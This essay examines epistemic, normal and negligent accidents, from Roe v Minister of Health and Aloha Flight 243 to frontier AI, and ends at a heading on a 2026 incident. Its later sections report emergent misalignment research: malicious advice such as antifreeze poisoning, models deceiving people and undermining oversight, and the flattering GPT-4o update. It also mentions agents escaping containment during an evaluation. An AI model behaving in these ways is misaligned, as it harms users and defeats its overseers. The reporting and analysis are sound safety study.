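# AI failures that no one could have foreseen, and what regulators should do about them

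## What is a failure that no one could have known about?

An epistemic accident is a technological failure that results from a belief engineers had good reason to hold but that later proved false. The sociologist John Downer proposed the term in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) for failures that happen even though the people responsible did competent work by the standards of their time. The idea is part of a wider study of why technologies fail, which social scientists took up in earnest in the late 1970s. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem when deciding whether to blame someone for a danger that nobody in their position knew about.

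In a well-known English case, Albert Woolley and Cecil Roe each had a minor operation at a hospital in Chesterfield on 13 October 1947. The same anaesthetist, Dr Graham, gave each of them a spinal injection of a drug called nupercaine, and the injections left both men permanently paralysed from the waist down. They sued for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. They lost, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954).

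The nupercaine came in sealed glass ampoules. Anaesthetists worried that a needle might brush the unsterile outside of the glass and carry an infection into the spine, so Graham's senior colleague began to store the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, and Graham did the same. Graham knew that phenol could get in through a crack, which he called a "terribly serious danger", and he inspected every ampoule before he used it. He did not know that glass can have cracks too fine to see or feel that still let fluid through. The trial judge found that enough phenol had seeped into both ampoules through such cracks to destroy the nerves, while leaving enough nupercaine to numb the patient.

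A competent anaesthetist in 1947 would not have known of the risk, so Graham was not negligent. As Lord Justice Denning said in a line lawyers still quote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." In 1951 a leading textbook warned against storing ampoules in disinfecting spirit, and Denning added that a hospital which continued to do so after that warning could not complain if it was found negligent. The legal test of foreseeability is whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of this kind. The answer changed for the same physical act because, after the warning, an anaesthetist could fairly be expected to know of the risk.

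The Court of Appeal judged Graham by what competent anaesthetists generally knew, so it did not need to find that no one could have known. Some hospitals, and the drug's manufacturer, already stained their disinfectant the colour of ink, which would have revealed a leak at once. The court did not think this enough to condemn Graham, who had never heard of the practice and had no motive for skipping a precaution that required only a sentence to a nurse. Denning also thought that somebody in the hospital must have handled the ampoules carelessly, but even that did not make the hospital liable, because all anyone could have expected from a jolted ampoule was the loss of some anaesthetic.

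Thirty years after the verdict, Graham told an interviewer that he blamed contamination of the needles or syringes during sterilisation. A later explanation is that staff had left descaling liquid in the sterilising pan that day instead of replacing it with water. This would explain the injuries without the coincidence that Denning found extraordinary, in which two ampoules used one after the other had invisible cracks of a kind that no experiment could reproduce, while every other ampoule was undamaged. If the later explanation is right, a standard example of blameless ignorance was an ordinary lapse that the investigation missed. The legal principle survives, but this possibility is a reason to examine the facts closely whenever somebody blames a failure on an unforeseeable cause.

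### Why sound work can still fail

By the court's account, Graham's mistake was a false belief about glass. Downer argues that every complex technology depends on beliefs like this and that no amount of diligence can verify them all.

Anyone who designs a machine has to believe things about its parts, such as how much load a metal will bear or how fast a crack will grow. Those beliefs come largely from tests. A test is useful partly because it differs from real use (a test flight carries no passengers), so its designer has to decide which differences matter. A test is representative if it matches real use in every respect that affects the result. Testers cannot be certain that a test is representative because, as Downer (2019) points out in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, the features that might affect a result are potentially endless, and testers can control only a finite number of them.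 They can run another test to check whether they left something out, but they have to choose what to include in that test too. Philosophers sometimes call this the problem of relevance, and it has no general solution.

Downer illustrates this kind of failure with a genetically modified soil bacterium that a German company developed in the 1990s to turn crop waste into alcohol. By his account, the US Environmental Protection Agency's initial safety tests used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon then put the live bacterium into soil that contained other micro-organisms, and wheat growing in it died within two weeks. Scientists dispute how close the world came to harm. Critics denied that the agency had formally approved field trials, and the lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, withdrew her statement that it had. The case is still a good illustration because sterile soil was a natural choice for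 assessors whose methods suited chemicals better than living things, but it lacked the micro-organisms that mattered to the result.

Independent checking helps less than one might hope, because the checker may share the designer's belief. Downer suggests that the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant was at least partly of this type. The plant's flood defences performed as designed, but the designers had underestimated the largest possible tsunami because the seismology of their day underestimated the largest possible offshore earthquake. Regulators assessed the defences with models that contained the same estimate. Downer concedes in a footnote that the science had arguably advanced by 2011, so the disaster fits this type less well if one expects operators to keep up. As with the anaesthetists' textbook, a belief that was well founded at first can become outdated while the equipment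 is still in use.

Downer concludes from this that epistemic accidents must exist. If even rigorous beliefs carry some uncertainty, and some accidents come from false beliefs, then some accidents will come from beliefs that people had good reason to hold. This argument shows only that any well-founded belief *might* be false. We know from history that some of them are false and that people die as a result. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other in 1954 before investigators worked out that the square windows concentrated stress at their corners. Downer's own main example is the roof failure on Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in 1988.

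Downer's conclusion does not show how common such accidents are, and he says that many failures, perhaps most, result from organisational errors that people could have avoided. It also does not imply that all engineering beliefs are equally shaky. He argues that the risk is greatest where designers go beyond established theory and past experience. His book *Rational Accidents* applies the argument to reactors, drilling platforms and other systems whose failure would be unacceptable.

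### Negligent, normal and epistemic failures

Most research on disasters has focused on avoidable ones. The British sociologist Barry Turner, whose work Downer summarises, found in the 1970s that disasters regularly followed a series of warnings that people could have acted on but did not. More recently, in January 2024, a panel broke free from an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* treats this as a simple, preventable error of manufacturing or maintenance, which looks like the opposite of an epistemic accident. A preventable error like this may amount to negligence, but that is for a court to decide.

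A normal accident can happen without a glaring lapse or a false theory. In 1981 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that some systems will sooner or later fail through an unlucky combination of small, familiar faults, however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are frequent. Two properties make a system prone to them: complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's later book, no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. In a tightly coupled system, a process has to run on once it starts, and there is little slack for anyone to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so trouble in its sociology department will not bring down physics.

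Perrow's model case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, all as they should have. But the valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

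In the control room, an indicator light showed the valve as closed. According to Perrow, the light registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. No instrument measured the water level around the core directly, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was high and rising, and they feared that the tank would fill completely, which could damage the system. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. Two of the plant's one or two thousand valves were also closed because someone had forgotten to reopen them after a routine test. Engineers had seen each of these kinds of fault before.

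The table sets out how the kinds differ in principle. The columns on normal and epistemic accidents largely follow Downer.

| | Negligent failure | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone did not take reasonable care | Small, familiar faults combined in an unlucky way | A well-founded belief about the system was false |
| Warning signs | Present, and a careful person would have acted on them | Present, but indistinguishable from everyday faults until afterwards | Perhaps visible, but experts had no reason to read them as warnings |
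| Chance of recurrence | High until practice improves | Very low for the same sequence; some other sequence is likely | High wherever the same belief is in use |
| What people can learn | How to follow or enforce known precautions | Little about the parts; mainly that the system is too complex or has too little slack | Something new about the technology, which they can use to correct designs and tests |

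Suppose that small faults in a plant could combine in a billion independent ways, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring during the plant's life. The chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000, or about 63 per cent. But each particular combination remains very unlikely, so a safeguard against the one that caused last year's accident barely reduces the risk of another. An accident caused by a false belief is more likely to recur, because every machine built on that belief has the same weakness, as when the second Comet was lost to the same cause as the first.

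Three Mile Island is a less clear example of an unforeseeable failure than its fame suggests. Perrow reports that the same type of valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, it stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water for the same reason as the operators in Pennsylvania later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity and escaped damage. Engineers at the company that built both reactors then asked in writing for a warning to other plants, but the request was still circulating within the company when Three Mile Island failed. Perrow replies that utilities sent the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year and that nobody could have known in advance which ones mattered. This seems right about a leaking valve or an odd reading, but it is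 much less persuasive about Davis-Besse, where the events were so similar to those at Three Mile Island.

Others have read the accident as a failure of management and oversight. A National Academies publication attributes it to unwieldy machinery, poorly trained or incompetent operators, and regulation that lulled managers into neglecting their own responsibilities. *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (Hopkins, 2001) examines whether the classification fits. The claim that such accidents teach little is also open to doubt. The NRC credits the sweeping changes that followed, including better operator training and instruments and at least two resident inspectors for each plant, with reducing the risk. But Perrow notes that the new instruction about emergency water proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that the authorities moved back towards the old one.

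These are idealized categories, and a real accident can involve more than one of them. Classifying each cause of an accident is probably more useful than arguing over a single label for the whole accident.

### Frontier AI and the regulator's tools

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or summarise a medical record, whether or not its developers had that task in mind. An agent is such a model with access to tools, for example a web browser or a company's files, and permission to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Nobody can list every way people will use such a system, so it is hard to say what a representative test should cover. New models also arrive quickly, so experience with one version may not carry over to the next. Downer expects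 epistemic accidents where technology is novel in these ways.

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions, and when the program misbehaves someone can, at least in principle, find the faulty lines. The developers of a frontier model instead write a training procedure. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The procedure gives it an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over enormous amounts of data. Later stages reward outputs that score well with human or automated graders. No one writes down the rules that the finished model follows, and researchers can so far recover only part of them by studying the parameters. Confidence in the model therefore depends largely on tests of its behaviour, whereas an aircraft engineer also has a theory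 of metals. This does not make every surprising failure of an AI system an epistemic accident. Downer separates what engineers know they do not understand from errors in what they think they understand, and a developer who knows that it cannot predict its model does not hold a well-founded belief that could turn out to be wrong.

Regulators and courts have several tools for dealing with dangerous technology, including certification, liability and incident investigation. Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an approved body, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is meant to keep unsafe systems out of service before they cause harm. Liability makes someone pay after harm has occurred, which compensates the victim and gives others a reason to take care. In negligence the defendant pays only if at fault, while under strict liability the defendant pays regardless. Some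 strict regimes allow a state-of-the-art defence, which lets a producer avoid liability if the knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Incident investigation aims to find out what happened so that other people can avoid a repetition, and it can succeed without blaming anyone.

### Blame, prevention and compensation

Blame, prevention and compensation are separate questions, but they are easy to mistake for one because a single finding largely settles all three in a plain case of negligence. If a mechanic skipped an inspection, the mechanic or the employer is to blame, enforcing inspections will prevent the next failure, and the employer pays.

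In the Chesterfield case, the questions of blame, learning and compensation had separate answers. The judges blamed nobody. The profession still had something to learn, and a textbook was already recommending that anaesthetists change their practice before the case reached the Court of Appeal. The two patients received nothing. Denning argued that if hospitals had to pay for everything that went wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients' good. That is a fair argument against calling a careful doctor negligent, but a weaker one against compensating the patients in some other way, which a court hearing a negligence claim had no power to arrange.

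The practical danger for a regulator is treating "not at fault" as "no action needed". An epistemic accident calls for an especially quick response, because every other copy of the system still depends on the same false belief. With AI, there could be a great many copies running on the same parameters. A developer may deserve no blame for the first failure and still have to withdraw the model the same day. After a normal accident, by contrast, repairing the part that failed may achieve very little, and the regulator has to ask whether the system needs more slack or should exist in its present form.

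Perrow observed that owners and managers like to call an accident unique when they can, because nobody is liable for a freak event. Companies could use the label "epistemic" the same way. Downer foresaw that people would invoke his concept to deny culpability, and he offered no simple rule for telling when they are right, partly because every epistemic accident looks foreseeable once it has happened.

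## How can such a failure be told apart from negligence?

On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 carrying 95 people in flight. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the cabin and killed her, and eight other people suffered serious injuries before the pilots landed on Maui. Downer considers this an epistemic accident, but the official investigators blamed it mainly on poor maintenance. Both accept nearly the same physical facts, so the case shows what separates a well-founded mistake from a lack of care.

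The skin of a 737 consists of thin aluminium panels whose edges overlap by about three inches. On early models, Boeing relied on glue to carry the load across each overlap, called a lap joint, and fastened it with three rows of rivets. According to *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the glue was hard to apply and some joints bonded badly or not at all. Moisture got in and corroded the metal, the rivets had to carry the load instead, and small cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers call this multiple site damage. It is dangerous because the small cracks are hard to detect and can suddenly join into a long one.

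### Flight 243 as an epistemic accident

Boeing expected the skin might crack and designed it to fail safely. Metal strips called tear straps divided it into ten-inch squares. A crack that reached a strap would change direction, so the skin would flap open over a small area and let the air out without endangering the aircraft. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. As Downer explains, engineers also believed that no crack could grow from an invisible size to 40 inches between two routine inspections. They had not allowed for a row of cracks joining up at once.

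Tests seemed to confirm these beliefs. Boeing assumed that the worst rupture would come from a broken engine blade, so its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. To test for metal fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, without producing major cracks. But that half fuselage was new, properly glued and tested in a dry laboratory, whereas the aircraft that failed was 19 years old, had faulty joints and flew in warm, salty air. The official investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also wrote in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA, that the fatigue test had probably produced no cracks because the joints were good quality to begin with.

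Downer's reading explains why competent engineers and regulators approved the design, and why the roof came off when it should have flapped open. It also fits the FAA's later requirement for full-scale tests showing that widespread fatigue damage will not occur within an aircraft's design life. It explains much less about the years between the aircraft's manufacture and its failure. Downer deals with the airline's maintenance in a footnote, observing that American accident reports conventionally assign blame and that maintenance anywhere looks messier up close than on paper. He offers the case to illustrate his argument and accepts that knowledgeable readers may prefer another explanation.

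### Flight 243 as a failure of maintenance

The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the airline maintenance programme's failure to detect the unglued joints and fatigue damage. It also criticises the airline's managers, the FAA, and the lack of a complete remedy after Boeing's early trouble with the glue.

The warnings began eighteen years before the accident. Operators first reported corrosion in the joints in 1970. Boeing abandoned the glued design in 1972 and told operators to inspect the older aircraft. In 1974, before anyone had seen a fatigue crack in service, it told them to look for those too, because it expected cracks to form if an aircraft flew for long with unglued joints. Aloha reported the first such crack in 1984. After a foreign airline reported several more in April 1987, Boeing issued an alert calling for all the lap joints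 to be inspected. That October, Boeing found multiple site cracking in its continued testing of a rear fuselage section. The FAA then made inspections compulsory, but only for one pair of joints. The roof failed along a different joint, which Boeing's alert had covered and where Aloha had once found a 7.5-inch crack on another of its 737s.

Aloha's aircraft made unusually short flights. Fatigue in a fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights, because each one pressurises the cabin, but Aloha scheduled its major inspections by hours in the air. It also split each major inspection into 52 separate jobs spread over eight years, so nobody assessed the whole aircraft at once. Two of its inspectors had only two hours of formal training in finding hidden cracks. The inspector who first carried out the compulsory check on the aircraft could not explain what signs of corrosion to look for. After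 the accident, investigators found bulging skin, popped rivets and flaking paint along the joints of almost every 737 in the fleet.

This reading explains why the failure happened to this aircraft at this airline, and how existing methods could have prevented it. But the NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the tear straps, so it does not explain why a missed crack led to the loss of the roof. Joseph Nall, one of the five board members, voted against the statement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989), Nall thought responsibility belonged to the whole airline system, which had been slow to deal with ageing aircraft.

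The two readings are compatible because they concern different beliefs. Boeing's engineers had good grounds for many years to believe that the skin would tear safely, but Aloha's staff did not have good grounds to believe that the joints were fit to fly. The engineers' belief also made the staff's belief more dangerous. Because everyone expected skin damage to be obvious, Boeing left the fuselage skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft. This reasonable error removed a check that might have caught the airline's poor inspections. According to the FAA's summary, the history of the joints was "widely known", but people did not fully understand its implications.

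### Five questions for sorting a case

An investigator should therefore ask about a specific belief that specific people held at a specific time. Courts have their own tests of foreseeability, but the questions below can help anyone who must decide how much weight to give a claim that a failure came as a surprise.

| Question | Evidence of an epistemic accident | Evidence of negligence |
|---|---|---|
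| Did anyone in the world know of the danger? | No researcher, competitor or user had identified it | Someone had, and a competent firm would have come across the finding |
| Could the developer have found out at reasonable cost? | Only a test that nobody had reason to run would have revealed it | A standard or cheap check would have revealed it |
| Were there warnings? | The signs looked like many others that came to nothing | The signs were specific, repeated or getting worse |
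| Who received them? | People who had no way of connecting them | Someone with the knowledge and authority to act |
| Was the ignorance chosen? | The developer looked carefully and missed it | The developer avoided looking, or released the system before studying it |

The answer to the first question is rarely enough to settle a case. Some hospitals already stained their disinfectant before the Chesterfield injections, but the court did not expect Graham to have heard of the practice. A large company with its own researchers has less excuse than one anaesthetist for missing a published result.

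Whether a failure was foreseeable also depends on how narrowly the danger is described. No one can predict which legal citation a language model will invent next, but it is well known that such models invent citations. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) therefore rejects the "black box" defence that some lawyers have offered after filing fabricated material, and treats fabrication as a foreseeable engineering risk. That seems right, because failing to predict the particular instance is no excuse when the kind of failure is well known.

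Warnings inside a company are also hard to assess, because the person who sees one may not be the person who decides what to do about it. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI developer cannot claim ignorance of risks recorded in its own system's logs. This is reasonable if the logs are clear enough for someone to act on. The paper would also treat developers as knowing the risks reflected in their training data. But frontier models learn from so much published text that almost every documented danger would then count as known, including many that no competent engineer would have connected with the product.

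A firm can choose ignorance in several ways. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) separates wilful blindness, where a firm deliberately avoids a process that would reveal the truth, from recklessness, where it knows its methods are weak and relies on them anyway. Negligence is milder, and means failing to set up a way to discover flaws. In the paper's example, a developer trains a medical AI mostly on patients from one demographic group and never sets up checks of how it performs on others. Suppose instead that a developer cancels a two-month study of its model to meet a launch date, and the model then fails in a way the study would have revealed. Nobody at the company foresaw the failure because the company chose not to complete the study.

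### Fukushima and Challenger

At Fukushima, the evidence of tsunami risk grew while the plant was running. Nöggerath, Geller and Gusiakov (2011) consider the 1960s design of the plant's tsunami defences arguably only just acceptable on the data then available, but write that the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, ignored later evidence that a large earthquake and tsunami were likely. About ten years before the disaster, according to Ewing and Ritsema (2011), Japanese scientists had described a major earthquake and tsunami that occurred in the year 869.

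Downer, who cites this article for his concession about Fukushima, adds that keeping up would mean redesigning and rebuilding nuclear plants as contested science changes. That is a fair point about cost, but an operator can respond to new evidence without rebuilding everything. It can recalculate the largest likely flood and protect the cooling system's power supply, the loss of which led to the meltdowns. *The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) reports that an independent commission and the official Japanese inquiry both attributed the disaster to human failings. The original designers can plausibly claim that their mistake was well founded, but that claim is much weaker for the people running the plant in 2011.

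The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. On earlier flights, all of which returned safely, engineers had recorded hot gas damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at the rockets' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, argued against flying because temperatures were forecast to be below freezing and the seals might fail, but managers overruled them.

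Downer suggests that Challenger, too, could be an epistemic accident. A complex machine departs from its predicted behaviour in many ways, so the engineers could not have known beforehand which departures mattered. This is plausible for the first signs of erosion, but much less so for the final decision to launch. Specialists had named the component, the condition and the likely failure, and had told people who could stop the launch. Waiting for warmer weather would also have done little harm compared with losing the shuttle and its crew.

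### Do organisations drift into disaster?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan drew a different lesson from Challenger. Her 1996 book on the launch decision describes the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to regard the breach as normal. People can do this in good faith. The managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, but their organisation had taught them to treat each successful flight as further evidence that O-ring erosion was acceptable. The NTSB described something similar at Aloha, where pilots and mechanics had come to accept the classic signs of corrosion as normal.

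Vaughan's account is a serious challenge to any plea of surprise, because it shows how a belief can be sincere and widely shared without being well founded. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply it to frontier AI companies. They identify four mechanisms:

- Commercial pressure shifts the burden of proof onto those who argue for caution.
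- Past success creates false confidence.
- The division of labour keeps safety information from the people who make decisions.
- Outside oversight loses its independence.

They argue that all four now operate together in AI development, and mention the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation. If they are right, a company could complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens within the process.

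Barkett and colleagues acknowledge how little this proves. They chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Measuring that would require a comparison with organisations that had the same pressures and did not fail. They also concede that a company that rewrites its safety policy may be drifting or may be learning. They propose a test that can be applied before an accident happens. If the company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety findings, and if it is drifting, they should follow moves by its competitors.

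Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach a similar conclusion from systems safety, which looks for the causes of accidents in the whole arrangement of machines, people and incentives. They call it a misconception that disasters such as Challenger and Fukushima were freak accidents, and say that people knew the risks beforehand but did not act on them. One of their AI examples is a healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it. Judged by the five questions, this case falls well towards the avoidable end, because unequal access to healthcare was well known and the developers could have compared the model's scores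 with patients' actual health.

Still, Kroll and colleagues do not rule out surprise. They write that accidents can happen when every component works as intended, and that designers would probably have removed a dangerous behaviour if they had foreseen it. They disagree with Downer largely about whether the signs before an accident differed from the ordinary irregularities of a working system, which can only be settled case by case.

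### Hindsight and the plea of surprise

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias is a particular problem for accident investigators, who start from the wreckage and work backwards to the signs that preceded it. One passenger on Flight 243 noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding and told nobody. The passenger had no way of knowing whether the crack mattered, though it looks like an obvious warning now.

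Suppose that 1,000 ageing aircraft have visible corrosion along their joints and one of them is going to lose its roof. The corrosion looks like an obvious warning after the accident, but beforehand it meant only a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. An investigator judging how clear a warning was therefore has to count the similar signs that no accident followed. Even so, a careful operator would guard against some unlikely failures. One in a thousand is a high risk for an aircraft full of people, and an inspection costs little compared with an accident.

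In hindsight, people can also blame the wrong person. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a larger system fails. Their example is the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car that killed a cyclist in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

Companies have the opposite bias, since an unforeseeable failure is easier to excuse than negligence. Aloha's president, Maurice Myers, said there was "substantial evidence that those multiple cracks were not detectable" and that the airline had complied fully with FAA requirements. Evidence from the wider industry gave his claim some support, because inspectors later found similar cracks in other old 737s. But according to the Los Angeles Times, a metallurgist told the board that a repaired piece of the aircraft's skin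 still contained cracks under, between and beside the patches. The FAA's review concludes that the electrical inspection required in 1987 would have detected cracks in that joint. Investigators could not establish whether the airline had done the inspection badly or not at all.

The best protection against both biases is a judgement made before the failure. In November 1987, five months before the accident, Boeing evaluated Aloha's maintenance at the airline's request. Its team, which could not have been influenced by hindsight, reported that the most heavily used 737s had deteriorated and that Aloha needed a structural engineer immediately. Boeing discussed these findings only with the airline. The FAA's inspectors visited a month later, looked mainly at manuals and records, and reported nothing about the aircraft's structure.

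### A difference of degree

No sharp line separates an epistemic accident from negligence. Knowledge spreads gradually, checks become easier, and some people can see a warning that others would miss. The belief that a 737's skin would tear safely was well founded when Boeing first tested it, but less so after Boeing's own tests had shown multiple site cracking. By 1988, Aloha had little reason to be confident in its joints.

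To place a new case on this scale, an investigator would need records that predate the failure. Test plans show what the developer considered and why it left things out. Written objections, and the replies to them, show who knew what. Logs of earlier anomalies, including harmless ones, show how much the one that preceded the failure stood out. An investigator could also give outside experts the records of several similar systems, without revealing which one failed, and ask which looked dangerous. If the experts cannot pick out the one that failed, the developer's claim that it was surprised becomes more credible. A developer that kept no such records may still have been unlucky, but it will struggle to show that its belief was well founded.

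## Have frontier AI systems failed in this way yet?

Frontier AI has surprised its developers, but the best-documented accidents outside the laboratory look mostly avoidable. The strongest candidate for an epistemic failure is a February 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The other two failures, both outside the laboratory, were a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025 and an intrusion by OpenAI's models into another company's systems in 2026. People saw signs of trouble before each one and carried on.

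### Insecure code and malicious advice

Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. They were studying whether language models can describe their own habits, so they fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers used 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw.

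The fine-tuned model rated its own code at 15 out of 100 for security, which was fair. It also rated itself at only 40 out of 100 for alignment, meaning how well its goals match human values. The researchers found this odd and began asking it about other subjects. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and advice to a user fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

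Such answers came up 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave them. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment and found it in other companies' models too. The effect did not appear when they trained a model on secure code, or when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So flawed code alone did not cause the effect. It seems to have mattered that the examples showed an assistant slipping insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

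Before publishing, the group asked researchers who did not know the results how surprising they would find each outcome on a long list that included the real ones. Accident investigators can rarely take this precaution. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, reported that the researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. After publication, many people online called the result obvious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in *On Emergent Misalignment* and doubted that most of the commenters had expected anything like it. Without the survey, it would have been hard to show that their claim was hindsight.

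Later work has explained much of the effect. A language model learns from text about all sorts of characters, including villains, and an assistant that quietly sabotages people's software resembles a villain. On this account, the model could already behave maliciously before fine-tuning, and the insecure code made it more likely to. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified a pattern that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening the pattern made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions less so. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

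Other researchers have since added to this explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a similar pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such patterns to web pages about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution.

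Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to trivial features of the training data. For example, misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once until the experimenters corrected for differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that any single rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. The percentages above are therefore rough, and rates from different papers are hard to compare. The effect was a surprise whatever its exact rate, because hardly anyone had expected it at all.

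Judged by the five questions, this case falls near the epistemic end. Nobody seems to have described the effect beforehand. Testing for it would have taken little effort, but nobody had much reason to ask a coding model about marriage. The one warning sign was the low alignment score, and the people who saw it followed it up.

It is less clear that experts had good reason for their mistaken belief that narrow training has narrow effects. No established theory supported it, and a survey of their expectations can't establish how good their reasons were. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that the results confirmed a growing suspicion that all current alignment methods are superficial.

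The experiment also harmed nobody, so it is at most an epistemic failure and not yet an accident. Wang and colleagues got weaker results under more realistic conditions. Fine-tuning on text written by real people produced broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or started out slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, although they did deceive people and undermine oversight more often.

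Developers no longer have whatever excuse they had in 2024, much as anaesthetists no longer had theirs once the 1951 textbook was published. A company that fine-tunes a model today and tests it only on the new task could hardly claim to be surprised if the model misbehaves on other tasks.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company saw that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

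OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in a controlled comparison with the old version. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update tracked sycophancy.

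Some staff testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about a change in its tone and style. But the test results were good, and OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later said this was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

The comparison with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people tend to like flattery. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the training and the check had the same weakness, as the design and the regulators' assessment did at Fukushima.

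OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. That interaction was partly bad luck and resembles a normal accident, but OpenAI also evaluated the combined changes before release, so a suitable test at that stage could have caught the problem however it arose.

The failure was mostly avoidable. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, had researchers working on related problems, and explicitly discouraged sycophancy in its published rules for its models. A test was also feasible, since OpenAI began adding one to its release process within days. The testers' warning was vague, and it is hard to judge without knowing how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI's account does not mention. Still, because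 nobody had measured the danger, even a vague warning was a good reason to spend a few more days investigating.

OpenAI can more plausibly claim to have been surprised by how much harm the flaw could do. It said people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. This made a known flaw more dangerous, but the company's tests had stayed much the same.

### The Hugging Face incident

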